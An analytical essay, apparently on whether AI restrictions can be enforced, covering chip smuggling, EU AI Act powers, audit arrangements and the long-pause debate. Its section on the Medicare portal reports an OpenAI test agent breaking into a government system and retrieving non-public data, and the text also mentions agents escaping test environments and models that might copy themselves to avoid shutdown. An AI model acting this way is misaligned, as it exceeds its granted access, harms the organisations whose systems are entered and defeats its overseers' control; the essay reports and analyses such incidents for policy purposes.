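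Lui's case is one of several. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's newer B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025 involving the same route through shell companies and false papers, and says that the budget of the agency policing the trade is a fraction of the money involved.

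Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a blog post that calls for charging smugglers as spies, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI. By the end of 2025, according to that estimate, the smuggled computing power was equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, possibly a third of the country's total. The upper figure is more than five times the lower, and the post doesn't explain how Epoch arrived at them.

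At the 2025 price of about $30,000 for an H100, the range is very roughly $9 billion to $48 billion of hardware. The servers in the Lui indictment would be between 0.6% and 3.4% of that. The Super Micro case, if prosecutors prove it, would be a much larger share. These numbers are a poor basis for estimating the probability of detection, because the range is so wide and most of the cases are unproven.

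The controls can still be useful despite smuggling on this scale. China might have bought far more chips without them, and buyers who pay middlemen presumably get less for their money. The United States wants to keep a lead over China, which it can do even if some chips are smuggled. Much less smuggling would be enough to undermine a ban on dangerous training runs. At the low end of Epoch's range, the smuggled chips would fill almost three data centres of 100,000 H100s, each able to exceed the draft treaty's training limit within hours.

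### A prohibition that keeps changing

The government has also changed what it forbids. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips going to most of the world, including Malaysia and Singapore. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. In April the Trump administration had also stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits, but by August it was allowing them again.

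These reversals make the enforcement record harder to interpret. If smuggling falls after the government relaxes a rule, inspectors may have improved, or buyers may be getting the same chips legally. Frequent changes also give companies a reason to lobby instead of adapting. Nvidia and AMD, another chip designer, have pressed for looser restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times, while some members of Congress want tighter ones. They disagree about how much the United States should give up in sales to slow China down, and better tracking of chips wouldn't settle that.

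### Europe's bans and duties

The European Union's AI Act forbids some uses of AI, such as social scoring. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. National authorities and the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforce the new ban. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

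On the first day of the ban, the Commission used its powers under a separate law on online platforms to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they kept "nudification" apps away from users. These companies are useful gatekeepers because most people get apps through a few stores. But somebody who runs a downloaded image model on a home computer doesn't need a store, and the authorities would probably learn of it only if a victim complained. A larger inspectorate would not remove this weakness in traceability.

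The Act's other main part places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion, which could still be small compared with the gain from a leading model, though losing European customers might cost the company more than the fine. The maximum fine for offering a nudification app is more than twice the maximum for failing to secure a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

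The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when the AI Office sent two sets of information requests. One concerned the safety and security of models, including testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

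It is uncertain whether companies had to answer these requests. Mondaq calls information requests under the Act legally binding, but also explains that, for some AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it gives the office a misleading answer. A request issued by formal decision carries wider penalties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August letters to providers were titled "Simple request for information", but found them less simple than that title suggested.

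The companies answered. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the AI Office was still analysing the replies. By then it had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked how many such incidents there had been and how many had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the first step is always a request for information and that formal investigations may follow. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered one to change anything.

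Four months is too short to call this a failure. A regulator that fined companies before reading their answers would probably lose in court. A bigger worry is that the law leaves room for argument about what a company must do. Virkkunen says that providers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, conclude that even the EU's rules do not require a third party. The most detailed instructions are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that signed it, and no official technical standard for these models exists yet. If the Commission accused a company of inadequate testing, the company could therefore dispute what counts as adequate.

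### Twenty jurisdictions, few powers

The EU is unusual in that it can impose fines. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 "middle powers", which they define as places that host no frontier AI developer but still influence how people use AI. Their sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They read 101 laws, guidelines and strategies, recorded each provision, and noted where a jurisdiction had none. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The table gives some of their counts.

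| What the study counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Provisions on testing models or checking claims about them | 136 |
| Of those, provisions in binding law | 6 |
| Of those, binding duties on the developer of the model | 2 |
| Jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI | 11 |
| Of those, jurisdictions whose body can act on what it finds | 1 |
| Absolute bans on some use, capability or result | 39 |
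| Of those, bans that name a way to detect violations | 12 |

The two binding duties on developers are in the EU and South Korea, and the EU's AI Office is the only evaluation body that can act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of the world's most capable models, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it can't require companies to change them. Five of the nine bodies that the study classes as dedicated AI regulators have no enforcement powers.

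The strictest bans are the least monitored. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans are usually in criminal codes or ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary police work or fear of a bad reputation. Conditional bans tend to belong to administrative systems that already have supervisors. A legislature that chooses an absolute ban to sound firm may therefore end up with a rule that nobody monitors.

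Testing has a similar problem. Of the 136 provisions, 90 allow or require the organisation to assess itself, and 30 allow an independent assessor. Most name a type of test without defining what counts as failing it. Fewer than a quarter of the rules on assessing risk require anyone to send the result to a named authority, so in many places a company could find a serious danger and keep the report to itself.

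Legislatures could close these gaps by giving the institutes powers, defining what counts as failure and requiring companies to share their results. None of the gaps comes from the difficulty of inspecting AI. Four of the jurisdictions (Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria) have drafted bills that would make testing models mandatory, but none of the bills has passed. In Chile, two experts told the researchers that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the government's text at public hearings, and that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it.

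Middle powers also face a limit that legislation can't easily fix, because they have to regulate models that foreign companies build and can't withdraw a licence they never issued. They can threaten to close their markets, which is a serious threat from the EU but a much weaker one from a small country.

The counts may understate what some governments can do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", even though no law compels them. The counts may also make the EU look stronger than it is, because the study based its categories partly on the EU's own Act, as the study acknowledges. They cover only formal powers, and an agency with every power in the table could still lack the engineers to use them.

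### Audits by statute and by promise

That study excludes the United States and China because they host the leading developers. Two recent arrangements in the United States rely on audits but differ in who can require them.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks its promises risks only embarrassment and the government's displeasure. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits by law.

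That difference would matter most when an audit was about to go against a company. The company might keep a voluntary promise for years while doing so was easy, then drop it when the auditor wanted to delay a valuable release. The accord's supporters could reply that the companies signed it at once, whereas Congress might take years to pass a law, if it passed one at all. An early promise can also establish practices that a later law makes compulsory.

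If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors could be as tempted as competing ship certifiers to pass bad work. Auditing a model is also harder than inspecting a ship in port, because a model's dangerous behaviour may appear only in rare circumstances.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

Officials can't enforce a rule if they don't know somebody has broken it. An incident in Australia shows that they may not find out for a long time.

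Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was internally testing an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent, assigned to research medical spending, first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

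| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
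| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the incident |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June and OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August, probably in American time. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, but the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

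The delay had three parts with different causes. First, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the break-in for up to 54 days. OpenAI found it only when it searched back through billions of test and training runs for misbehaviour. The company had the evidence all along, but there were too many runs for anyone to read as they arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). This part of the delay comes closest to a weakness of the technology, although better monitoring on either side might have shortened it.

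OpenAI then waited about 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, but no Australian law set a deadline for reporting. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later told parliament they would welcome a duty to report such incidents and acknowledged that reporting was still up to them.

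An ordinary administrative failure caused the last nine days of delay. OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for public tips, which the agency checked once a day. A named contact and a telephone number would have prevented most of this delay.

Australian criminal law prohibits computer intrusion, and the deputy prime minister said the incident raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the agent broke no current law. Intrusion offences are presumably hard to apply here partly because they were written for people who mean to break in, and OpenAI said its models had taken actions that it did not intend.

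In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. It plans to require AI companies to report misbehaviour and cyber incidents within a set time, to create a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and to consider an offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties. A company that expects punishment for every incident it reports has a reason not to look hard for incidents. The government intends to introduce the bill in 2027, so for now companies decide whether to report.

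The EU already requires companies to report serious AI incidents. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some, but that the Commission had learned of others from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A similar duty in Australia might have saved most of the 29 days that OpenAI spent checking, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI found the incident.

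## Whether an AI ban would outgrow ordinary enforcement

Reporting deadlines and better-staffed regulators could close many of these gaps within a few years. But a ban on advanced AI might have to last for decades, and in that time the forbidden work could become much cheaper and easier to hide. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that keeping a ban for that long would probably require a global police state.

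### From tax havens to a police state

Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He defined advanced AI as a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. His estimate rested partly on the possibility that a short pause could turn into a long one. Nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe, so officials might never feel able to lift the pause.

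He starts with tax havens. Governments would collect more revenue if every country taxed capital at a reasonable rate, but a country that undercuts the others attracts their money, and repeated international efforts haven't stopped this. A country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than any tax haven, because AI could do the work of people. He thought such a country might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

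Based on one estimate of how much computing a human brain does, he reckoned that about 10²⁴ FLOP should eventually be enough to train a model with human-level abilities. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945, so if a ban raised hardware prices by 1,000%, the trend could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better methods were cutting costs even faster. In computer vision, they had halved the computation needed to reach a given performance about every nine months.

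Once someone trained such a model, others could copy it cheaply, perhaps onto consumer devices. The human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, which suggests that human-level intelligence doesn't need a data centre.

To enforce a lasting AI ban, governments would have to stop people from improving chips and from publishing better methods, which people ordinarily regard as free speech. To show what surveillance this might require, Matthew Barnett quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a world where everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck and officers watch the recordings. Barnett was uncertain of his conclusion that a ban could lead to a police state, and he applied it only to a ban lasting more than a few decades. He also thought an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, but saw no strong evidence that such a catastrophe was coming. Nora Belrose's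 *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) similarly concluded that enforcing a global pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

The comparison with tax havens is imperfect because training a large model requires chips, most of which come from a handful of suppliers, while a tax haven needs little more than a statute and some banks. Cutting off the chip supply might well stop a small country from training one, though probably not China.

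The step about hardware prices assumes that investment would continue under a ban. A commenter on the essay objected that computing has become cheaper largely because it is profitable to sell, and that a ban severe enough to raise prices tenfold would remove much of that incentive. The $1 million figure also depends on much better methods. By mid-2025, developers had trained dozens of models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none could do nearly all human intellectual work.

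### Human clones and copied models

Another commenter asked how many human clones had been born in a world without a police state, and suggested that a taboo could stop AI in the same way. Matthew Barnett thought a taboo lasting many decades was possible but unlikely. The table gives his reasons and the commenter's replies.

| | Matthew Barnett's contrast | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Several well-funded companies are trying to build advanced AI. That was probably never true of human cloning. | Eugenics was once popular in polite society. |
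| Cost | Cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars. Training advanced AI might eventually cost $1 million, and copies would cost almost nothing. | None |
| Payoff | AI offers a larger gain, and sooner. | Without a way to make AI safe, the result would be extinction. |
| Shared technology | The chips also run video games, which nobody wants to ban. | At first, governments would need to ban only large concentrations of chips. |
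| Disgust | Few people find software repellent. | They might once robots can do their jobs. |
| Agreement on the danger | The arguments are speculative, and a dangerous model might appear safe. | The commenter conceded that this was a massive problem. |

The history of human cloning supports Matthew Barnett's point about effort and payoff, because AI faces neither the medical failures nor the weak demand that seem to have held cloning back. The commenter is more convincing about shared technology, at least for now, because a rule that covers only large clusters doesn't affect people who play video games. That will change once a few ordinary chips are enough to train a dangerous model. How soon that happens depends mainly on how fast training methods improve.

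### What a violator would gain

A company that could catch up with its leading competitors by breaking an AI ban would have a lot to gain. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic earned more revenue per employee than major public technology companies. Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026) found that China's six leading AI firms earned only about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Competition for researchers also suggests that companies expect large returns. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago recounts that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused and reportedly added another half a billion.

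Countries' gains from AI have so far been much smaller than those Matthew Barnett predicts. To become richer than the rest of the world combined in ten years, a country with a quarter of the world's output would have to grow about 12% a year faster than everyone else. Epoch estimated in August 2026 that official statistics had understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss a contribution from Nvidia. Barnett's prediction is about models that can replace most workers, so the small gains to date don't refute it, but a government deciding whether to break a ban would be relying on a forecast.

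Current revenue is also a poor measure of the gain from violation. If a ban allowed companies to keep selling today's models, a violator would gain only the extra value of a better one. A company that trained the better model in secret couldn't openly sell access to it, because customers and competitors would notice. It could use the model for its own research, but it would have to wait for much of the commercial reward until it could safely reveal the violation. A government wouldn't have this problem, since it could use the model secretly for espionage or weapons design.

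Companies can also try to prevent a ban or have it repealed, as the embryo-editing companies are doing. *The Closing Window* cites a February 2026 report by the campaign group Public Citizen that one in four US federal lobbyists now works on AI.

All these calculations assume that the builder survives to enjoy the reward. Let q be the builder's own estimate of the probability that the model causes a catastrophe, and L what the builder would lose in one. An undetected violation is then worth, on average,

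(1 − q)G − qL,

which is negative when q is greater than G/(G + L). If the builder would lose nine times what it hopes to gain, it should hold back whenever it puts the risk above 10%, even if there are no inspectors.

This restraint weakens if a builder expects a rival to go ahead anyway. Suppose that if this builder holds back, somebody else will build an equally risky model with probability r. Holding back then avoids only part of the danger, and the threshold rises to G/(G + (1 − r)L). With r at 90%, the builder in the example would go ahead unless it put the risk above 53%. A ban is therefore easier to maintain when people expect it to hold, because each builder has less reason to think somebody else will cause the catastrophe anyway.

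Several people made this point to Matthew Barnett in less mathematical terms. One wrote that dictators wouldn't want to lose power to a superintelligence. Another argued that if a country got rich from advanced AI without disaster, it would have shown that AI could be made safe, which would remove the reason for the ban. Barnett replied that governments often gamble, as they do by burning fossil fuels, and that a single defector is enough to break a ban. Sweden, for example, broke with other Western countries over Covid lockdowns despite having access to the same evidence.

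Whether an AI ban holds depends on the builder least worried about the risk. If 20 organisations could build a banned model and each had an independent 10% chance of considering the risk acceptable, the chance that at least one would is 88%. But their judgements would not be independent. One commenter gave each of ten major powers a 20% chance of supporting a pause and multiplied these to get odds of about one in ten million that all would agree. Another pointed out that the powers would be looking at the same evidence, so if one became convinced of the danger, the others probably would too. Clear evidence would make both a treaty and compliance with it much more likely. At present informed people disagree about the danger, so a ban would have to restrain builders who think the danger is imaginary.

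### Running a model on a few chips

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an external hard drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 16-chip clusters that the draft treaty leaves unregistered could hold a model of that size.

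A government that discovered a dangerous model could order the developer to delete it, but other governments couldn't be sure that every copy was gone. Training normally leaves many copies on different chips, along with saved earlier versions. Someone might also have extracted the weights by measuring a chip's power use or other physical signals while it ran, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. Peter Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

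His regime therefore concentrates on training. Monitoring every cluster able to run a dangerous model could mean watching thousands of small sites instead of a few large ones, and running models gets cheaper every year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better methods alone cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

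This supports Matthew Barnett's point about copying but also limits it. As long as nobody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, there is nothing to copy, and enforcement can concentrate on the few places with enough chips to train one.

### How fast a compute limit wears out

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, 1,000 times the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of m each year, the run will fit under the ceiling after ln(1,000)/ln(m) years. The last column of the table shows when it would fit under 10²² FLOP, below which the treaty requires no permission.

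| Yearly improvement in methods | Time to fit under the ceiling | Time until no permission is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 14.7 years | 24.5 years |
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 5 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

By the end of the last column's period, a single H100 could train the model in about four months. Officials could lower the limits as methods improved, but they would have to find and register smaller and smaller clusters. Peter Barnett expects controls based on computing power to become infeasible if one consumer chip is ever enough.

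Published estimates span this whole range. The usual figure of about three times a year comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six. In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Anson Ho guesses ten times but thinks anything from two to 50 is plausible. He warns that the data are poor and that one of his earlier studies may have overestimated the rate by a factor of up to nine because it assumed all laboratories had equally good methods.

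The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, its author identified each model that reached it with less computation than any before, then fitted a line through these models to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median rate was 16 times a year, and an average using weights the author chose was 60. He forecast about 20 times for the following year, with a range from two to 200.

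MIRI measured how much computation developers needed to match an ability that another developer had already achieved. Some developers can do this by training on a stronger model's answers, which greatly reduces the computation. In one early example, a smaller model kept 97% of a larger one's abilities with 3% of the computation. If a ban had stopped everyone from training the stronger model, nobody could train on its answers, so progress under the ban might well be slower than MIRI's estimates suggest.

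Experiments give another reason to expect slower progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern features from a small model and measured how much more computation it needed. Together, all the features they tested made the model only about eight times as efficient, even including the switch from an older network design to the Transformer, today's standard design. At small scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement in total, or a factor of about 1.5 a year.

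The team then trained both designs at different sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. When they extended the trend to 2023 computing budgets, the Transformer and a better way of balancing model size against data accounted for 88% of the improvement they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress credited to steady invention may therefore have come from using a few inventions on larger and larger computers. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach later estimated improvement at about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and model size stay the same.

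If this is right, a limit on computing would also slow the progress that makes the limit less effective over time. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the team extrapolated the results by five orders of magnitude. They also left out most of the gains from better data and from training after the main run. Ho thinks better data may explain a large part of recent progress, and developers could keep improving their data under a compute limit.

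### Training across many small sites

A violator could also spread one large training run across many small clusters. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters, whose 1,600 chips would cost about $48 million, could finish in just over a week if they worked together perfectly. They would be slower in practice because the sites have to exchange results over the internet, but researchers keep finding ways to reduce the communication required. Peter Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way, using computers whose owners didn't have to trust one another.

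The draft treaty forbids this, but inspectors would have to find the sites. Peter Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, which would help if each site had to hold a large part of the model. Internet providers could also look for unusual traffic, although a competent violator might disguise it. If neither worked, governments could register smaller clusters or leave the search to intelligence agencies.

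A distributed run carries the risk that someone hosting part of it will report the violator. If a hundred different people host the clusters and each has an independent 2% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 87%. A government could avoid that risk by putting all the clusters in its own buildings, and a company could avoid it by renting the sites under false names. As with He Jiankui's forged papers, the number of people who handle part of the work matters less if they don't know what it is.

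### Outlawing better methods

Peter Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for going further. It points out that a single paper in 2017 made it practical to train today's language models on commercial chips, and argues that another such discovery could put dangerous AI within reach of consumer hardware.

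According to the page, a ban on publishing new methods would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest. The percentage is a guess. If it is right, the ban would fail to deter 70 of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, or 1,000 of a million people with basic technical knowledge. Administrators could handle the universities and companies, but they would have no register of the people who had decided to carry on in secret.

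How much damage those people could do depends on what research requires. Matthew Barnett believed that small experiments and freely shared papers produced most of the progress in methods. The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* describes a literature review which found that the most important advances took a lot of computing power to develop and test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that progress in methods requires more and more computing for experiments. If so, underground researchers with a few chips would struggle to find the next large improvement, though they could still make many small ones.

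The field also has few leading researchers, so a government might find it hard to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed. That obstacle would disappear if AI models could do the research themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software could then improve itself quickly without more hardware, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could hinder this too. Inspectors would learn little about a model's work by interviewing researchers, so a ban that began after such models existed would be much harder to enforce.

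Matthew Barnett's worry about free speech seems strongest for restrictions on research. Unlike a rule about data centres, which affects a few hundred buildings and their owners, a rule about ideas could affect anybody who writes a paper. Officials would have to read a lot of lawful work to find the forbidden part.

### When one success is enough

Anyone who holds a stolen or secretly trained AI model can give copies to others, whereas a cloned or edited child doesn't give anyone else the means to make another. If everyone with a copy gives one to a new person each month, one copy becomes more than 1,000 in ten months.

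A ban that can't tolerate any violations needs far more reliable detection than one that can tolerate a few. Suppose builders make 100 serious attempts over several decades, and officials have an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is still 63%. To lower it to 5%, officials would have to stop 99.95% of attempts. If officials stopped 99% of the same number of cloning attempts, about one cloned child would be born in several decades, and most people would call that ban successful.

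Deterrence matters more in this situation because it reduces the number of attempts. If there were only five, a 99% chance of stopping each one would leave about a 5% chance that at least one succeeded. The harm also depends on what the copied model can do. A copy of a model that helps people write software would do little damage, and even a model that could help with a weapon might leave time for countermeasures. The extreme case is a model that can copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down. Peter Barnett cites a RAND report on possible ways to stop such a model, including shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, but even these might not work.

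Some failures of an AI ban would be easier to repair than others. Peter Barnett thinks governments could recover if somebody tampered with their monitoring devices or a state refused inspections. Finding hardware that had spread widely would be difficult. He considers it almost impossible to undo the spread of better methods or the creation of a dangerous model.

### Heninger's reply

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote AI Impacts' studies of technological restraint, replied to Matthew Barnett and others in October 2023. He asked readers to imagine telling somebody in 1978 that no new nuclear power plants would be built in the United States until 2023. That person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, a regulator kept making its rules stricter while the rest of the economy continued to grow.

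Heninger argued that stopping innovation is easier than stopping a finished technology from spreading. Most new work in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and if regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. Countries that ignore international rules rarely attract the people and investors they would need. Only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, even though the weapons offer an enormous military advantage and many more countries could have them. Most of the ten had help or copied existing designs.

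He also thought a ban would slow the progress that Matthew Barnett expected to defeat it. Investors would put their money elsewhere, researchers would change fields and methods would improve much more slowly. Politicians might be less tempted to break the ban than economic models imply, because they hear extravagant promises about many technologies and can't easily tell which are true.

This is a good answer to the claim that only a police state could keep a ban for a few decades, but it is less reassuring about a ban that must never fail. As Heninger noted, the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and went on making them. American electricity companies could also replace nuclear power with coal and gas, while a country that gave up advanced AI might have no comparable substitute. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, argues that nobody can prevent a technology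 with quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago, who quotes this argument, objects that it can't be tested, because its supporters can always say that any technology people gave up wasn't important enough.

Heninger and Matthew Barnett disagree less about short periods than their conclusions suggest. Heninger's evidence mostly concerns restraint that has lasted about 50 years, and he thinks it is useful for judging a ban of 100 years but of little use for judging one of 1,000. Matthew Barnett expected a police state to become necessary after a few decades, but accepted that ordinary regulation could produce a long pause, as it did with American reactors. Heninger doubts that a police state would last any longer, because an institution survives only if each generation believes in it.

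### Between a licensing office and a police state

Governments also have many options between licensing and total surveillance. They have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons with spies, sanctions and occasional interceptions, and most of their citizens have hardly noticed. The same website's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* points out that nuclear treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay added that if a ban began to require extreme surveillance, Western countries would almost certainly abandon it. On that view, the ban's collapse is the likelier danger. Barnett disagreed, noting that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies.

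A ban could therefore need more than routine administration long before it required a police state. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that even if inspectors could detect every violation, governments that obeyed a pause would have no way to enforce it against a powerful government that didn't. Peter Barnett accepts that in extreme cases states might have to use military force against AI projects, and thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own countries would probably be willing to use it. They may be willing to use it against a small state, but an attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so each of those two countries would have to rely mainly on the other's fear of AI to keep it compliant.

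### The premises that decide the dispute

The disagreement depends most on how long the ban has to last and how much it slows progress in methods. A limit set 1,000 times below the dangerous level would last ten years only if methods improved by less than a factor of two each year, and 30 years only if they improved by less than a factor of about 1.26. Most published estimates are higher than either figure, but they describe a period when companies were spending heavily on research and training ever larger models. Gundlach's experiments suggest that progress at a fixed scale might be slow enough for a ban to last ten years, and perhaps somewhat longer. But even his figure of 1.6 times a year is too fast for a 30-year ban, unless the ban also discouraged a good deal of research, as Heninger expects.

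A ban would also be easier to administer if it began before anybody had trained a model that is dangerous or can automate AI research. The main task would then be to monitor large clusters and their suppliers, and licensed companies and inspectors could do much of this work. Once such a model existed, officials would have to search for copies running on a few chips, and licensing would do little to stop somebody who already had a copy.

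Whether routine enforcement is enough also depends on how dangerous the forbidden models are and whether governments agree about the danger. If the danger is modest, some violations would be tolerable and routine enforcement may be enough, though governments would have less reason to give up the benefits of AI. If one model could cause a global catastrophe, the ban needs nearly perfect enforcement, but a government that believed this would also have much less to gain from cheating. Enforcement is hardest when the danger is real but a government capable of building the models refuses to believe in it, because its leaders would see no reason to hold back and inspectors can't enter without its consent.
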